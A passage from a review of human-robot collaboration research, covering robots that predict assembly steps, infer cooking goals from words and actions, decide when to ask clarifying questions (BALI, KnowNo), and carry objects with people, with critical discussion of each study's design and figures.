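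Asking gained much more, about 2.2 steps per aeroplane, in a follow-up study that suited it. The researchers moved "keeping the same part", a feature they knew people used, to the list of candidates. They also let participants keep their tools, so that more of them would choose steps by part. In the main study, the only feature on the list was the space a part takes up. Seven of the 18 participants said they had considered it, and only four departed far enough from the forecast to trigger the question.

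### Working with the proactive robot

The main study compared two robots. The reactive one stayed in its starting position until the person had selected parts on a screen. The proactive one reached for the parts it predicted the person would need next and selected them on the screen, so the person only had to confirm. If the prediction was wrong, the person chose the right parts, and the robot went back to its starting position before fetching them. The 18 participants, all graduate students, built the aeroplane once with each robot. The job took just under ten minutes with either robot, with no significant difference, though one of the team's two hopes had been to shorten it.

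People waited an average of 174 seconds with the proactive robot and 184 with the reactive one. The difference is statistically reliable but only 5%, and people still spent about three-tenths of the job waiting for parts. Each wrong prediction added time, which offset some of the time saved by correct ones.

The two robots differed more in participants' opinions than in task times. Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred the proactive robot. On a seven-point scale, they rated its intelligence at 5.4 and the reactive robot's at 3.4, and they also rated its contribution to the team higher. They rated the team's overall fluency higher with the proactive robot too, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Trust did not differ significantly, probably because the confirmation step kept both robots from ever delivering the wrong part.

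Some of this praise may have little to do with fetching early. Participants said they liked having fewer clicks to make and not having to remember the next step. They might have liked a reactive robot with the same suggestions on its screen for some of the same reasons, but the study didn't include one. Participants were also easier to predict than they would be in a workshop, because they practised every step, planned their order beforehand with the aim of finishing quickly, and then followed the plan.

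### Learning from other workers

A robot could skip the practice session if enough other people had already built the same product. Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) tried this with an IKEA bookcase in *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*. People can make the bookcase's 32 connections in an enormous number of orders. But most people made similar connections in a row, so the team first merged consecutive steps that needed the same parts into single events, such as "connect all the shelves". They then grouped people by the order of their events, and again by how they carried out each event. For example, some people attached every shelf on one side before starting on the other.

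The robot uses Bayes' rule to assign a new worker to a group. It scores each group by multiplying the group's size by the share of its members who began with the same events as the new worker.

The researchers tested this on 18 people, leaving out one at a time and predicting which parts that person would need next. Grouping by single actions gave 69% accuracy, grouping by events gave 80%, and the two stages together gave 82%. The problem is easier because the robot only needs to know which parts to bring. If all the shelves are already on the bench, it doesn't need to predict which one a person will attach first. At least four of the 18 belonged to no group, and predictions for them were poor. If nobody in the records started as the new worker did, every group scores zero and the robot has no basis for a prediction.

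In an online assembly game, 52 players finished about 17% faster with this kind of help than with none. The test with a physical robot was only a demonstration. Two people assembled the parts in an order the researchers had given them, and an experimenter typed in each step.

### Showing people whole schedules

Some preferences depend on circumstances that no practice session or record of past workers would contain. For example, a person may want to put off certain steps because a delivery is late or they have to leave at three. *Preference Elicitation and Incorporation for Human-Robot Task Scheduling* (Dhanaraj, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) proposed showing people complete schedules and letting them object in ordinary language.

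A scheduling program finds the shortest schedule for the whole team. It then looks for others that take at most 20% longer and differ from those it already has, measuring difference by the total change in the tasks' start times. This produces hundreds of schedules. The system groups them by features the person has said they care about, such as which tasks use scarce parts, and shows 20 that cover the range.

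The person might look at these and say that red tasks should come before blue ones. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, turns the sentence into a soft constraint, which is a condition that the schedule may break at a cost. The researchers gave the model worked examples and a small set of ready-made functions to build the code from. For this request the penalty is

penalty = Σ wᵢⱼ × (1 − xᵢⱼ)

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if red task i comes before blue task j and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢⱼ is how much that pair matters. Two red and two blue tasks make four pairs. If every weight is 10 and one pair is in the wrong order, the penalty is 10, so the program will lengthen the schedule by up to 10 units of time to put that pair right. It then produces new schedules and the person can object again.

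The evaluation was a case study in which four robots and one human were all simulated. The researchers wrote a story in which the human wanted one assembly finished early, tasks with scarce parts delayed, and inspections grouped together. The simulated human became aware of the first two wishes on seeing the first batch of schedules, and of the third only on seeing the next batch, where the inspections were scattered. Delaying the tasks with scarce parts conflicted with grouping the inspections, and the chosen schedule favoured grouping.

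The 20 schedules covered the range of possible wishes better than 20 random ones or the 20 cheapest. But a script decided what the human would notice. A real person comparing 20 schedules of dozens of tasks might miss the scattered inspections. The paper gives a successful example of GPT-4 translating a request into constraints, but doesn't measure how often GPT-4 got a request wrong. A badly translated wish still yields a valid schedule, and the person may not realise why it looks odd.

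The person's role also changes from choosing the order of the work to keeping to a schedule. The aeroplane robot follows whatever order its partner chooses, so a wrong prediction causes a delay of a few seconds. When one person and four robots share a schedule, a person who changes their mind halfway through could hold up all four robots.

### Faster than what?

The aeroplane study compared its robot with another robot. Unlike three other studies, it had no condition in which people worked alone, so its results can't show whether either robot was better than having no robot.

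In *Benchmarking human-robot collaborative assembly tasks*, Duarte, Neves and Neto (2024) had people build a model city from 3D-printed parts, sharing the steps with a robot arm in a set sequence. In *DECAF*, Giacomuzzo, Terreran and colleagues (2024) used an IKEA chair and a robot that chose its own next step to minimise the total time. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) asked people to build a coloured tower from memory while a small mobile robot brought bricks on request or on its own initiative.

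| Study | People | Time with the robot, compared with working alone | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte and colleagues | 15 | 205 seconds against 120, or 71% longer | 12 of 15 reported a lower workload with the robot |
| Giacomuzzo and colleagues | 10 | Shorter on average | Less physical effort, but more mental effort for some |
| Arreghini and colleagues | 18 | Longer, whether or not the robot waited for requests | 12 preferred the robot that took the initiative, 5 the one that waited, 1 working alone |

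How much a robot helps depends on what it saves the person from doing. In the model city, every part was within arm's reach. People could pick up several at once with both hands, but they had to wait for the robot arm, which moved slowly for safety. The chair's screws lay on a separate table, and the robot could bring them while the person did something else. It also helped carry the side of the chair. Having the robot fetch distant parts doesn't always save time, though. The tower builders had to stand up to fetch one brick in every layer, and they were still faster alone because they kept moving instead of waiting for a delivery.

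The tower study also shows that prediction saves little time when the robot is slow. An operator sitting nearby steered the robot, though participants believed the operator was only monitoring it, so errors in the robot's perception or planning can't explain the delay. The robot that took the initiative was no faster than the one that waited for requests, which matches the unchanged total time in the aeroplane study. People still liked it better, but the ones who preferred the robot that waited wanted more control. Dennler and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people also valued control over how a robot helped them.

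The favourable result for the chair calls for some caution. Each volunteer built the chair once alone and twice with the robot, but the paper doesn't give the order of the trials or report a significance test. If people worked alone first, practice would explain some of the improvement. Also, seven of the ten volunteers were robotics experts.

In simulations of the same chair, the learned policy took 134.6 units of time, under 3% less than the 138.1 taken by a robot that chose its steps at random. When every action had a 40% chance of failing, the learned policy took 209.6. For this chair, at least, how reliably the robot completed each step affected the total time far more than how well it chose its steps.

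DECAF rewards the robot only for saving time, and some volunteers found its choices surprising. They expected it to place all the screws and then all the rails. This is the same preference for doing similar steps in a row that the aeroplane features describe. Giacomuzzo and colleagues suggest adding this preference to the reward.

### Assistance without a model of preferences

A robot can also learn to help by imitation, without any weights or groups. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. For the training data, one person worked at the bench while another steered the robot arm by remote control, helping as a good partner would. The trained policy has no separate representation of what the person wants. It has to recognise from the scene that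 a hand is reaching out, or that somebody has started on the seat of a small chair and will need the matching screwdriver.

People could start assembling that chair with either the seat or the back. The researchers trained two models on 100 demonstrations, with both orders equally represented. One, π0.5, had already learned from a wide range of other robot tasks, and it completed all ten test runs. The other had no such training and succeeded in only one of the two orders, so balanced data were not enough to make it follow the person's choice.

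Both models plan in chunks of 16 movements, at ten per second in the training data, and this occasionally makes the robot offer a tool too early. If the person in a demonstration puts out a hand one second after a certain image, the first ten movements paired with that image are waiting and the last six are part of the handover. The policy therefore learns that a scene in which nobody is asking for anything sometimes calls for a handover. Xu and colleagues call this problem action leakage.

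One remedy is to carry out only the first four movements of each chunk and then plan again. The other, called steering, lets the robot carry out twelve. The robot generates several candidate chunks, favours those that stay near a known waiting position, and pulls its arm gently back towards that position. In a small test with a partner who stayed still for five minutes, the twelve-movement policy started about seven unwanted handovers without steering and none with it. But steering increased its response time to a real request from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

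Sixteen people then assembled a radio with each version, and all of them finished. Eleven preferred the version with twelve movements and steering, which they found smoother and faster. That version took less time and had fewer failures that needed a reset, but it fumbled more often and bumped people's hands eight times, compared with once for the cautious version. The questionnaires showed no significant differences.

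The study compared two versions of one policy, so it doesn't show whether an explicit model of preferences would have helped. It also had no comparison with people building the radio alone or with a robot that waited for instructions. The tasks suited a policy without memory, because a single view of the bench was enough to tell what the person needed. A single view doesn't reveal that someone likes to leave the hardest step until last. The aeroplane robot could set off for the right part before such a person moved, while a policy that reads only the current scene would have to wait for them to reach for something.

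## A cooking robot that asks clarifying questions

A person's words can reveal what they want before their actions do. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) compared inferring goals from actions alone with inferring them from both actions and instructions in a simulated grid world. The model found the goal faster and with less uncertainty when it also had instructions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system, CLIPS, which was more accurate and more helpful than methods that used only actions or only instructions.

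BALI, a cooking robot that Ghose and colleagues described in December 2025, combines words and actions in a kitchen where it has no list of possible dishes. The person starts by taking one step and saying roughly what they would like, such as "something sweet and healthy". The person and the robot then take turns to fetch, pour, mix, blend or cook.

### From a remark to the next step

BALI keeps a running summary, in ordinary sentences, of what the person has said and done. A language model reads the summary, proposes dishes that fit it and scores how likely each one is. These scores serve as the robot's belief. The model can add dishes as the session goes on, but the robot can only consider dishes that the model has proposed.

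The robot then uses attractor fields to work out which actions suit those dishes. Each dish, and each preference the person has stated, attracts some actions more strongly than others. Oatmeal would strongly attract pouring oats and barely attract using the blender, while "sweet" might attract fetching honey. BALI has no recipes to consult, so it uses a second language model to rate the strength of each attraction. In a version of the kitchen with known recipes, the robot can instead count how often each action appears in them, so an action that appears in most of the recorded ways to make oatmeal gets a high score.

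These scores set the costs in the robot's receding-horizon planning tree. If oatmeal and a fruit parfait are both plausible, fetching a bowl first has a lower cost than turning on the stove, because a bowl suits either dish.

### When to ask, and what

The robot asks a question when

H > c × log₂ n

Here H is the entropy of the robot's belief, n is the number of dishes on its current list, and c is the penalty for interrupting, which falls with time since the last question. The highest possible entropy for n dishes is log₂ n, so the rule compares the penalty with the robot's uncertainty as a share of that maximum.

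If four dishes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, or 0.68 of the 2-bit maximum, so the robot asks if the cost of asking is below about 0.68. With four equally likely dishes, it would ask if the cost were below 1.

Adding unlikely dishes to the list delays the robot's question. If the language model added twelve dishes with almost no probability, the entropy would barely change, but log₂ n would double to 4. The cost would then have to fall to 0.34 before the robot asked, even though it was no surer of the dish. The rule also ignores how informative the available question is. Ghose and colleagues summarise it as asking when the expected information gain outweighs the cost, but entropy is only the upper limit on that gain, so the robot may interrupt someone with a question that tells it much less.

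To choose a question, BALI compares how much each candidate is expected to reduce entropy, using the shortcut of treating all answers as equally likely. Suppose that, of the four dishes above, oatmeal has a probability of 0.7 and stew, parfait and smoothie have 0.1 each, and that the person always answers correctly. Asking "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" would then separate oatmeal from parfait, for example.

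| Question | Chance of each answer | Information gain | Gain according to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it oatmeal? | 70% yes, 30% no | 0.88 bits | 0.56 bits |
| Warm or chilled? | 80% warm, 20% chilled | 0.72 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Will you need the blender? | 10% yes, 90% no | 0.47 bits | 0.86 bits |

The shortcut ranks the three questions in exactly the wrong order. A "yes" to the blender question would identify the dish, but it has only a 10% chance of occurring, and the shortcut treats that chance as 50%. Even when all four dishes are equally likely, at 0.25 each, the shortcut still credits the blender question with 1.21 bits, which is more than any yes-or-no answer can carry. The robot can correct this with little computation by adding up the probabilities of the dishes that match each answer to get the probability of that answer.

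### What the questions added in simulation

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI with simulated humans who could make any of 30 recipes, from pasta to smoothies. They had a language model suggest 50 food preferences, such as "savory" and "breakfast", and matched these to the recipes by hand. Each of the 967 sessions used a different pair of preferences with at least one recipe in common. The recipes took 9 to 31 steps, with an average of 22.7.

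| Method, with no list of dishes | Extra steps | Right dish named | Last wrong guess, as share of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56% | 60% |
| Large language model alone | 11.40 | 45% | 70% |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 50% | 77% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 57% | 60% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 58% | 60% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75% | 6 to 7% |
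| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 79% | 6 to 7% |

BALI achieves most of its reduction in extra steps without asking questions. Without them, it took 6.5 fewer extra steps than the best of the other methods, and adding them removed another 0.8 with the small model. The large model's further gain can't be attributed to questions, because Ghose and colleagues don't report a result for that model without them.

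The robot asked roughly two questions per session, so with the small model each question saved about 0.4 of a step. The trials didn't count the time spent on questions. If hearing and answering a question takes half as long as a step, the team gains nothing.

A second set of simulations, in which the robot had the list of 30 recipes, suggests why knowing the dish made so little difference. Given only the list, BALI made 1.92 extra steps without questions. When it also had records of many ways to make each dish, the number fell to 0.12, although it still named the right dish only 68% of the time. So a robot that knows which steps the dishes share can help with almost no mistakes while it is unsure which dish it is making. Asking questions raised that accuracy to 95% and removed the remaining extra steps. Critical Decision Points, an earlier method that uses only actions, made 2.12 extra steps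 with similar records.

The accuracy and timing figures for BALI with questions are hard to reconcile. If the last wrong guess comes 7% of the way through a session, every later guess is right, so accuracy should be at least 93%. The same holds for averages over many sessions, yet the reported accuracy is 75% to 79%. A dozen other results in the paper satisfy this arithmetic. Sessions in which the robot never settled on the right dish may count towards accuracy but not towards timing. If this happened in about a fifth of sessions, the small model's figures would fit. BALI with questions also named the dish more accurately without a list (75%) than with one (64%), which is odd because the problem is harder without a list. The standard for a correct guess may have been looser when there was no list. The counts of extra steps don't depend on this, so they are safer evidence.

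Even those counts come from favourable conditions. The simulated humans never made mistakes or changed their minds, and they took strict turns with the robot. The differences between BALI and the other methods are statistically significant, but the 967 sessions reuse the same 30 recipes about 32 times each, so they provide less evidence than 967 independent sessions would.

### Three sessions with a physical robot

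The demonstration with a robot arm had three participants, all from the research group but not involved in the project. They cooked with mock ingredients, including coloured beads in place of liquids, and said each action aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise it on camera.

One participant asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie. The robot correctly expected a fruit dish but started blending while there were still ingredients to fetch. Another participant asked for something healthy and began a salad. Since the vegetables could have gone into several dishes, the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl. The participant answered "the bowl", which suggested a salad. The robot's later steps suited a salad, except for pouring oil into the bowl, which the participant counted as a mistake.

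The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, even with the small model and a tree only two steps deep. That would add up to about five minutes for a 23-step recipe. Ghose and colleagues suggest pruning more of the tree and reusing earlier scores. The demonstration had three people and no comparison condition, so it shows that the parts work together but not whether the robot helped.

### Inferring goals from dialogue alone

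The version of GOOD that did worst on extra steps in these simulations comes from *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024). A language model keeps a short list of goals written in ordinary sentences, adds new ones and removes those that no longer fit. GOOD then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which goal the person has. To estimate how likely the person's words are under each goal, this version has the language model play a person with that goal and computes the probability that it would say the same words. If "I'd like it warm" is four times as likely from somebody who wants oatmeal as from somebody who wants a parfait, the odds of oatmeal over parfait quadruple.

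This was a hard test for GOOD, because the simulated cooks revealed much of what they wanted through actions it couldn't use. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach, modelling how an observer comes up with plausible goals while watching somebody and then filters them by how well they explain the behaviour.

GOOD has changed since then. In the version that Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) present in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, the language model compares sets of goals two at a time and judges which is likelier. A win earns two points, a loss costs two, and a tie counts as one win or one loss for both, depending on whether the two sets look equally likely or equally unlikely. GOOD then scores each set by

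wins / (wins + losses)

Suppose oatmeal beats both parfait and smoothie, which tie as equally likely. Oatmeal has 4 points for wins and none for losses, so it scores 1. The other two each have 1 for wins and 2 for losses, so each scores 0.33. The scores rank the goals, but they add up to 1.67 rather than 1, so they aren't a probability distribution whose entropy a rule like BALI's could use. GOOD instead acts on sets that score above a threshold with low enough variance, and it can keep talking about the others.

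Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was certain to be among the candidates, pairwise comparison ranked it first every time, while asking the model for the most likely candidate worked 59% to 63% of the time. When the model generated the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded on only 33% of the questions, about the same as the other methods. This suggests that proposing the right goal may be harder than recognising it for an open-ended robot.

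*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* supports the same conclusion with about 30 hours of recordings from 363 real participants. People picked the right goal from a list 93% of the time, and the best vision-language model did so about 84% of the time. The benchmark separately tests writing the goal without a list, because a real assistant has to do that.

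In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that kept no explicit list of goals. Language models wrote the users' side of the conversations and did most of the scoring. In a small check, human raters broadly agreed with the scores. GOOD's large lead in interpretability is weaker evidence of an advantage, because the scoring penalised any system that didn't display its goals. Unlike the BALI trials, GOOD's framework allows for people who revise their goals as they talk.

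### Asking when more than one option remains

BALI's rule can fail when the language model is overconfident. If the model gives the wrong dish a probability of 0.97, the entropy is close to zero and the robot won't ask for a long time, if ever. KnowNo, the system in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), deals with overconfidence by checking the model's probabilities against cases with known answers.

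Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and every option above a threshold goes into a prediction set. If the set holds one option, the robot carries it out, and if it holds more, the robot asks the person to choose.

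The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios, labelled the correct option in each and recorded the probability the model gave it. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method sorts those 400 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 341st as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

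This reasoning does not depend on any assumption about the language model. A new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the chance that its correct option reaches the threshold is at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. If the model often gives the correct option a low probability, the threshold falls, the sets grow, and the robot asks more often.

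Reusing one set of 400 examples adds the risk that the set is unrepresentative, so KnowNo sets a slightly stricter threshold that works for 99% of such sets. For a task with several steps, it ranks each example by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

What KnowNo guarantees is a success rate averaged over many scenarios, under several conditions:

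- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the labelled examples.
- The text given to the language model describes the objects correctly.
- The robot can physically carry out the chosen step.
- The person picks the right option whenever the robot asks.

The 85% guarantee does not apply to any single decision. If the robot gave the four dishes probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, KnowNo with a threshold of 0.2 would start on the first dish without asking, however long it had been since the last question. With a threshold of 0.1, it would offer the person all four. BALI would ask once its interruption cost fell below 0.68. BALI's rule spaces out its questions but sets no target for how often the robot should succeed.

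Ren and colleagues also tested KnowNo on physical robots. In 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%, an arm sorted toy food for a simulated human who liked healthy items. With KnowNo, the arm completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method, tuned to plan equally well, asked on 72% of steps and in every trial. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot asked for help in 67% of trials with KnowNo and 81% with the simpler method.

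These results date from 2023. The number of questions KnowNo asks depends on its language model. In the kitchen scenarios, it reached its target success rate of 85% with both PaLM 2 and the weaker GPT-3.5, but with GPT-3.5 it asked questions 86% of the time. A better model should need fewer questions to reach the same success rate.

The conditions of the guarantee would be hard to meet in a shared kitchen. Labelling 400 examples of multi-step tasks took about four hours, and those examples might not represent a new cook with unusual tastes. People also give wrong answers. If a person answered wrongly one time in ten, a robot that asked in 67% of trials could see its success rate fall by nearly seven percentage points.

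The BALI trials didn't include KnowNo, so they can't show which rule interrupts people at better moments. Parts of the two designs could be combined, with KnowNo's threshold used to set when the robot asks and BALI's entropy calculation used to choose the question. Ren and colleagues suggested a combination of this kind, with open-ended questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences as much as possible.

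## Learning the goal from actions alone, and noticing when it changes

A robot can sometimes learn a person's aim without asking, by doing something that people with different aims will react to differently. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues tried this in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016) with a self-driving car that doesn't know whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention. The car edges into the driver's lane. An attentive driver brakes or speeds up, while a distracted one may carry on.

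Such a move is an information-gathering action, and it has an information gain just as a question does. Suppose the car considers attentive and distracted drivers equally likely. If it keeps to its own lane, both kinds of driver keep their speed and it learns nothing. If 90% of attentive drivers react to a nudge but only 20% of distracted ones do, the nudge gains about 0.40 bits. The car chooses its moves by maximising

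reward = H(belief now) − H(belief afterwards) + λ × task reward

where λ (lambda) sets how much the driving itself counts, including not crashing. In simulations, this car judged drivers more accurately than one that only watched. A user study, in which the researchers distracted some drivers with phones, pointed the same way. Sadigh and colleagues claimed only that the car got a better estimate of the driver, not that it did its own task better. They also left open whether people would put up with being tested like this.

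### Critical Decision Points

In a kitchen, a robot can gather information without provoking anybody, if it does its share of the work in the right order. Ghose and colleagues (2026) built a planner around Critical Decision Points, which are states where different goals call for different next actions. They score a state s, after a history of actions H, by how much the goals disagree:

M(s, H) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ), added up over every pair of goals i and j

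Here π̄ᵢ gives the probability of each next action if the person has goal i, averaged over the known ways of reaching it. D is a distance between two such distributions, such as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no action has positive probability under both.

Suppose the person is making a salad, a stew or a smoothie, and all three use tomato and kale.

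| State | Salad | Stew | Smoothie | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and kale on the shelf | Fetch tomato 60%, kale 40% | Fetch tomato 50%, kale 50% | Fetch tomato 40%, kale 60% | 0.4 |
| Tomato and kale on the counter | Kale into bowl 90%, fetch spoon 10% | Kale into pan 90%, fetch spoon 10% | Kale into blender 90%, fetch spoon 10% | 2.7 |

With the ingredients on the shelf, salad and stew differ by 0.1, stew and smoothie by 0.1, and salad and smoothie by 0.2, for a total of 0.4. With the ingredients on the counter, every pair differs by 0.9, for a total of 2.7 out of a possible 3. If the robot initially gives the three dishes equal probability, seeing the person fetch the tomato raises the probability of salad only from 33% to 40%, while seeing the kale go into the bowl is enough to identify the goal.

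D can also be a plain count of the policies that disagree. In the paper's example, four goals require moves up, down, left and right, so the count gives an M of 4. Total variation would give 6, one for each pair. A state becomes a Critical Decision Point when M exceeds a chosen threshold, so the threshold has to suit the measure. Two ways of making the same salad may require different moves, but that difference counts only if it helps distinguish the salad from another dish.

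Unlike information gain, M doesn't depend on what the robot currently believes. If the robot is already 98% sure of the salad, the state with the ingredients on the counter still has an M of 2.7, although its information gain has fallen from 1.43 bits to 0.15. A robot using M will therefore still head for such states when it is confident, which is wasteful if it is right but lets it find out if it is wrong.

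### How helping can steer a person

The kitchen planner looks four actions ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each step. It favours general robot actions, which occur in many of the known ways to make the dishes. It also favours actions likely to change its belief about the goal. To measure that change, it compares its belief based on the person's past actions with its belief after the imagined ones, rather than computing M directly.

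Much of the robot's influence over what the person does next comes from general actions, the steps that different dishes share. Nobody in this kitchen can repeat an action, so each shared step the robot takes is no longer available to the person. Suppose salad and stew share six steps and the person prefers to do those first. The person's first move that reveals which dish they are making comes on their seventh turn if the robot does other things, but on their fourth if it helps with the shared steps.

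An experiment with parts of the planner removed supports this explanation. With only the term for generality, the robot predicted the goal well but took unnecessary steps. With only the term for changing its belief, it took fewer unnecessary steps but predicted the goal poorly, even though that term was meant to reveal the goal. The complete planner did better than either version on every measure.

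### Comparison with information gain and Bayesian Delegation

Ghose and colleagues adapted the 2016 information-gathering method to the kitchen. Their version rewards actions that are expected to change the robot's belief and actions that fit the most likely dish. Suppose the robot's belief is 40% salad, 35% stew and 25% smoothie. Fetching a tomato is useful for all three dishes, while an onion is no use in a smoothie. A reward based on information and the most likely dish gives the tomato no particular advantage. If the robot's leading guess is wrong, both parts of the reward can favour a useless step.

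The other comparison method, Bayesian Delegation, comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, who designed it for a different problem. Their simulated cooks know the recipe but can't talk, so each has to infer who is doing which part of it. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four possible allocations, including both cooks working on the same sub-task. Each cook updates a belief over the allocations:

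P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × product over past steps of P(actions | allocation)

The probability of the actions follows the noisily rational rule, and the starting belief favours sub-tasks the cooks can finish soon. Each cook then acts on the most likely allocation.

In simulated grid kitchens modelled on the video game Overcooked, pairs using this method needed 35.3 time steps on average. Pairs that never updated their starting belief needed 37.6, and pairs that updated but began with all allocations equally likely needed 50.4. A sensible first guess therefore saved far more time than learning from the partner did. Wang and colleagues also showed 45 people short scenes of simulated cooks and asked what each cook was working on. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the alternatives did, but these people only watched the cooks and didn't work with one.

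The 2026 adaptation infers the dish instead of the sub-task, and it can be slow because recipes share so many steps. Suppose the two dishes start out equally likely, and each shared step is 1.2 times as likely from someone making a salad as from someone making a stew. It takes eight such steps to make the salad four times as likely as the stew, whereas a single step with a ratio of nine to one would make it nine times as likely. A robot using Bayes' rule is right to learn slowly from weak evidence, and the robot that seeks Critical Decision Points uses the same rule. But a robot using Bayesian Delegation doesn't try to bring about stronger evidence, and it acts on the leading dish even when the lead is tiny.

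The table shows how many extra steps each method added in simulation (30 recipes, with three trials each) and in two case studies with a physical robot arm. The recipes took 18.7 steps on average. The share of wasted turns is calculated from the simulated results, assuming the robot took half the turns and made all the extra steps.

| Method | Extra steps, simulated | Robot's turns wasted | Extra steps, kale and tomato smoothie | Extra steps, nut and chocolate parfait |
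|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Decision Points | 0.70 | 7% | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 55% | 7 | 8 |
| Critical Decision Points without history | 9.46 | 67% | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 74% | 10 | 10 |

In simulation, the full planner usually first guessed the right dish within the first third of a session and made its last wrong guess around the middle, earlier than the other methods. Using history seems to matter at least as much as seeking Critical Decision Points, because the version that seeks them but judges each state in isolation did worse than the information-gain method. On the physical robot, that version fetched a glass and a mixing spoon, which no recipe uses together.

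The simulation made the task easier for all four methods by leaving out mistakes and changes of mind. It also didn't let the robot wait. A robot that wasn't sure of the dish still had to act on its turn, so the methods that took longer to identify the dish made more extra steps than they would in a kitchen where a robot can pause. A method of the same name made about three times as many extra steps in BALI's trials, so the size of the lead also depends on the setup.

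The physical robot had one partner, a researcher on the project, who made the same first move with every method. The full planner began the smoothie with yogurt and water, and the researcher then added the distinctive ingredients. For the parfait, the planner confused two similar recipes and fetched unneeded strawberries and blueberries. The information-gain robot fetched an onion for the smoothie. A researcher who knows how the planner works might unintentionally make moves that reveal the goal, so these two sessions per method can't show how well the steering works on other people.

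Ghose and colleagues also tried the planner in a game of hide-and-seek, where the hider wants to conceal their goal. The robot first shows itself so that the hider flees towards a place where the possible routes divide. It then keeps out of sight, because a hider who sees it will dodge instead of following their route. With a researcher steering the hider, a robot that only closed in took 24 time steps longer than the planner to catch the hider, and one that explored at random took 39 longer.

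### Carrying a stick past an obstacle

*Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) gives better evidence that people respond well to this kind of behaviour. Each of the 24 participants worked with a wheeled robot to carry a light stick, just under a metre long, between them across a room with an obstacle in the middle. Both partners knew where the stick had to go, but they had not agreed whether to pass the obstacle on the left or the right.

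The robot estimates the chance of each side from the stick's position and from both partners' velocities. The position enters through the winding number w, the fraction of a full turn that the stick has made around the obstacle, with a sign for the direction. Before it considers the velocities, the robot uses

P(right) = 0.5 + 2w, kept between 0 and 1

At the start w is 0, so the chance is 50% and the entropy is 1 bit. Once the stick has moved 36 degrees around the obstacle, w is 0.1, the chance is 70% and the entropy is 0.88 bits. At 72 degrees the chance is 90% and the entropy is 0.47 bits. The robot uses this entropy to estimate how unsure its partner is.

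The controller, IC-MPC (implicit communication model predictive control), adds the entropy to the usual penalties for being far from the destination and close to the obstacle. This encourages the robot to reduce uncertainty by swinging to one side early. Yang and Mavrogiannis compared IC-MPC with the same controller without the entropy penalty, and with VRNN, a neural network that predicts the stick's path from human demonstrations. Each participant made three attempts with each controller, and the order of the controllers varied. A trial counted as a success if the stick reached its destination without hitting or rising over the obstacle, leaving the area, or falling.

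| Measure | IC-MPC | Without entropy cost | VRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials, out of 72 | 98.6% | 88.9% | 51.4% |
| Time in successful trials | 28.5 seconds | 28.9 seconds | 25.0 seconds |
| Competence (1 to 9) | 6.06 | 5.15 | 4.02 |
| Discomfort (1 to 9, lower is better) | 2.15 | 2.86 | 3.22 |
| Fluency (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 4.64 | 3.67 |

IC-MPC's advantages over both alternatives in competence, discomfort and fluency were statistically significant. People didn't find it significantly warmer, and they didn't move more smoothly around it. It was significantly slower than VRNN, partly because it took wider paths, but VRNN's time includes only the half of its trials that succeeded. The paper reports no significance test for the success rates.

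The controller without the entropy cost is the more useful comparison because it differs from IC-MPC only in that respect. VRNN sometimes predicted impossible orientations for the stick, so the researchers used only its predicted positions, which may have hurt its performance. Participants were told how often they had succeeded with a controller before they rated it, so some of the difference in perceived competence may reflect that score rather than how the robot behaved. Most participants were familiar with robots, and the robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, which gave everyone time to change course.

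The study shows that a robot can work better with people by moving in ways that reduce uncertainty. But the uncertainty was about a joint plan, which the robot could settle by going left. A kitchen robot can't make a person want a salad by deciding to make one, so it has to create a situation where it can see what the person chooses, which is harder.

### When the goal changes

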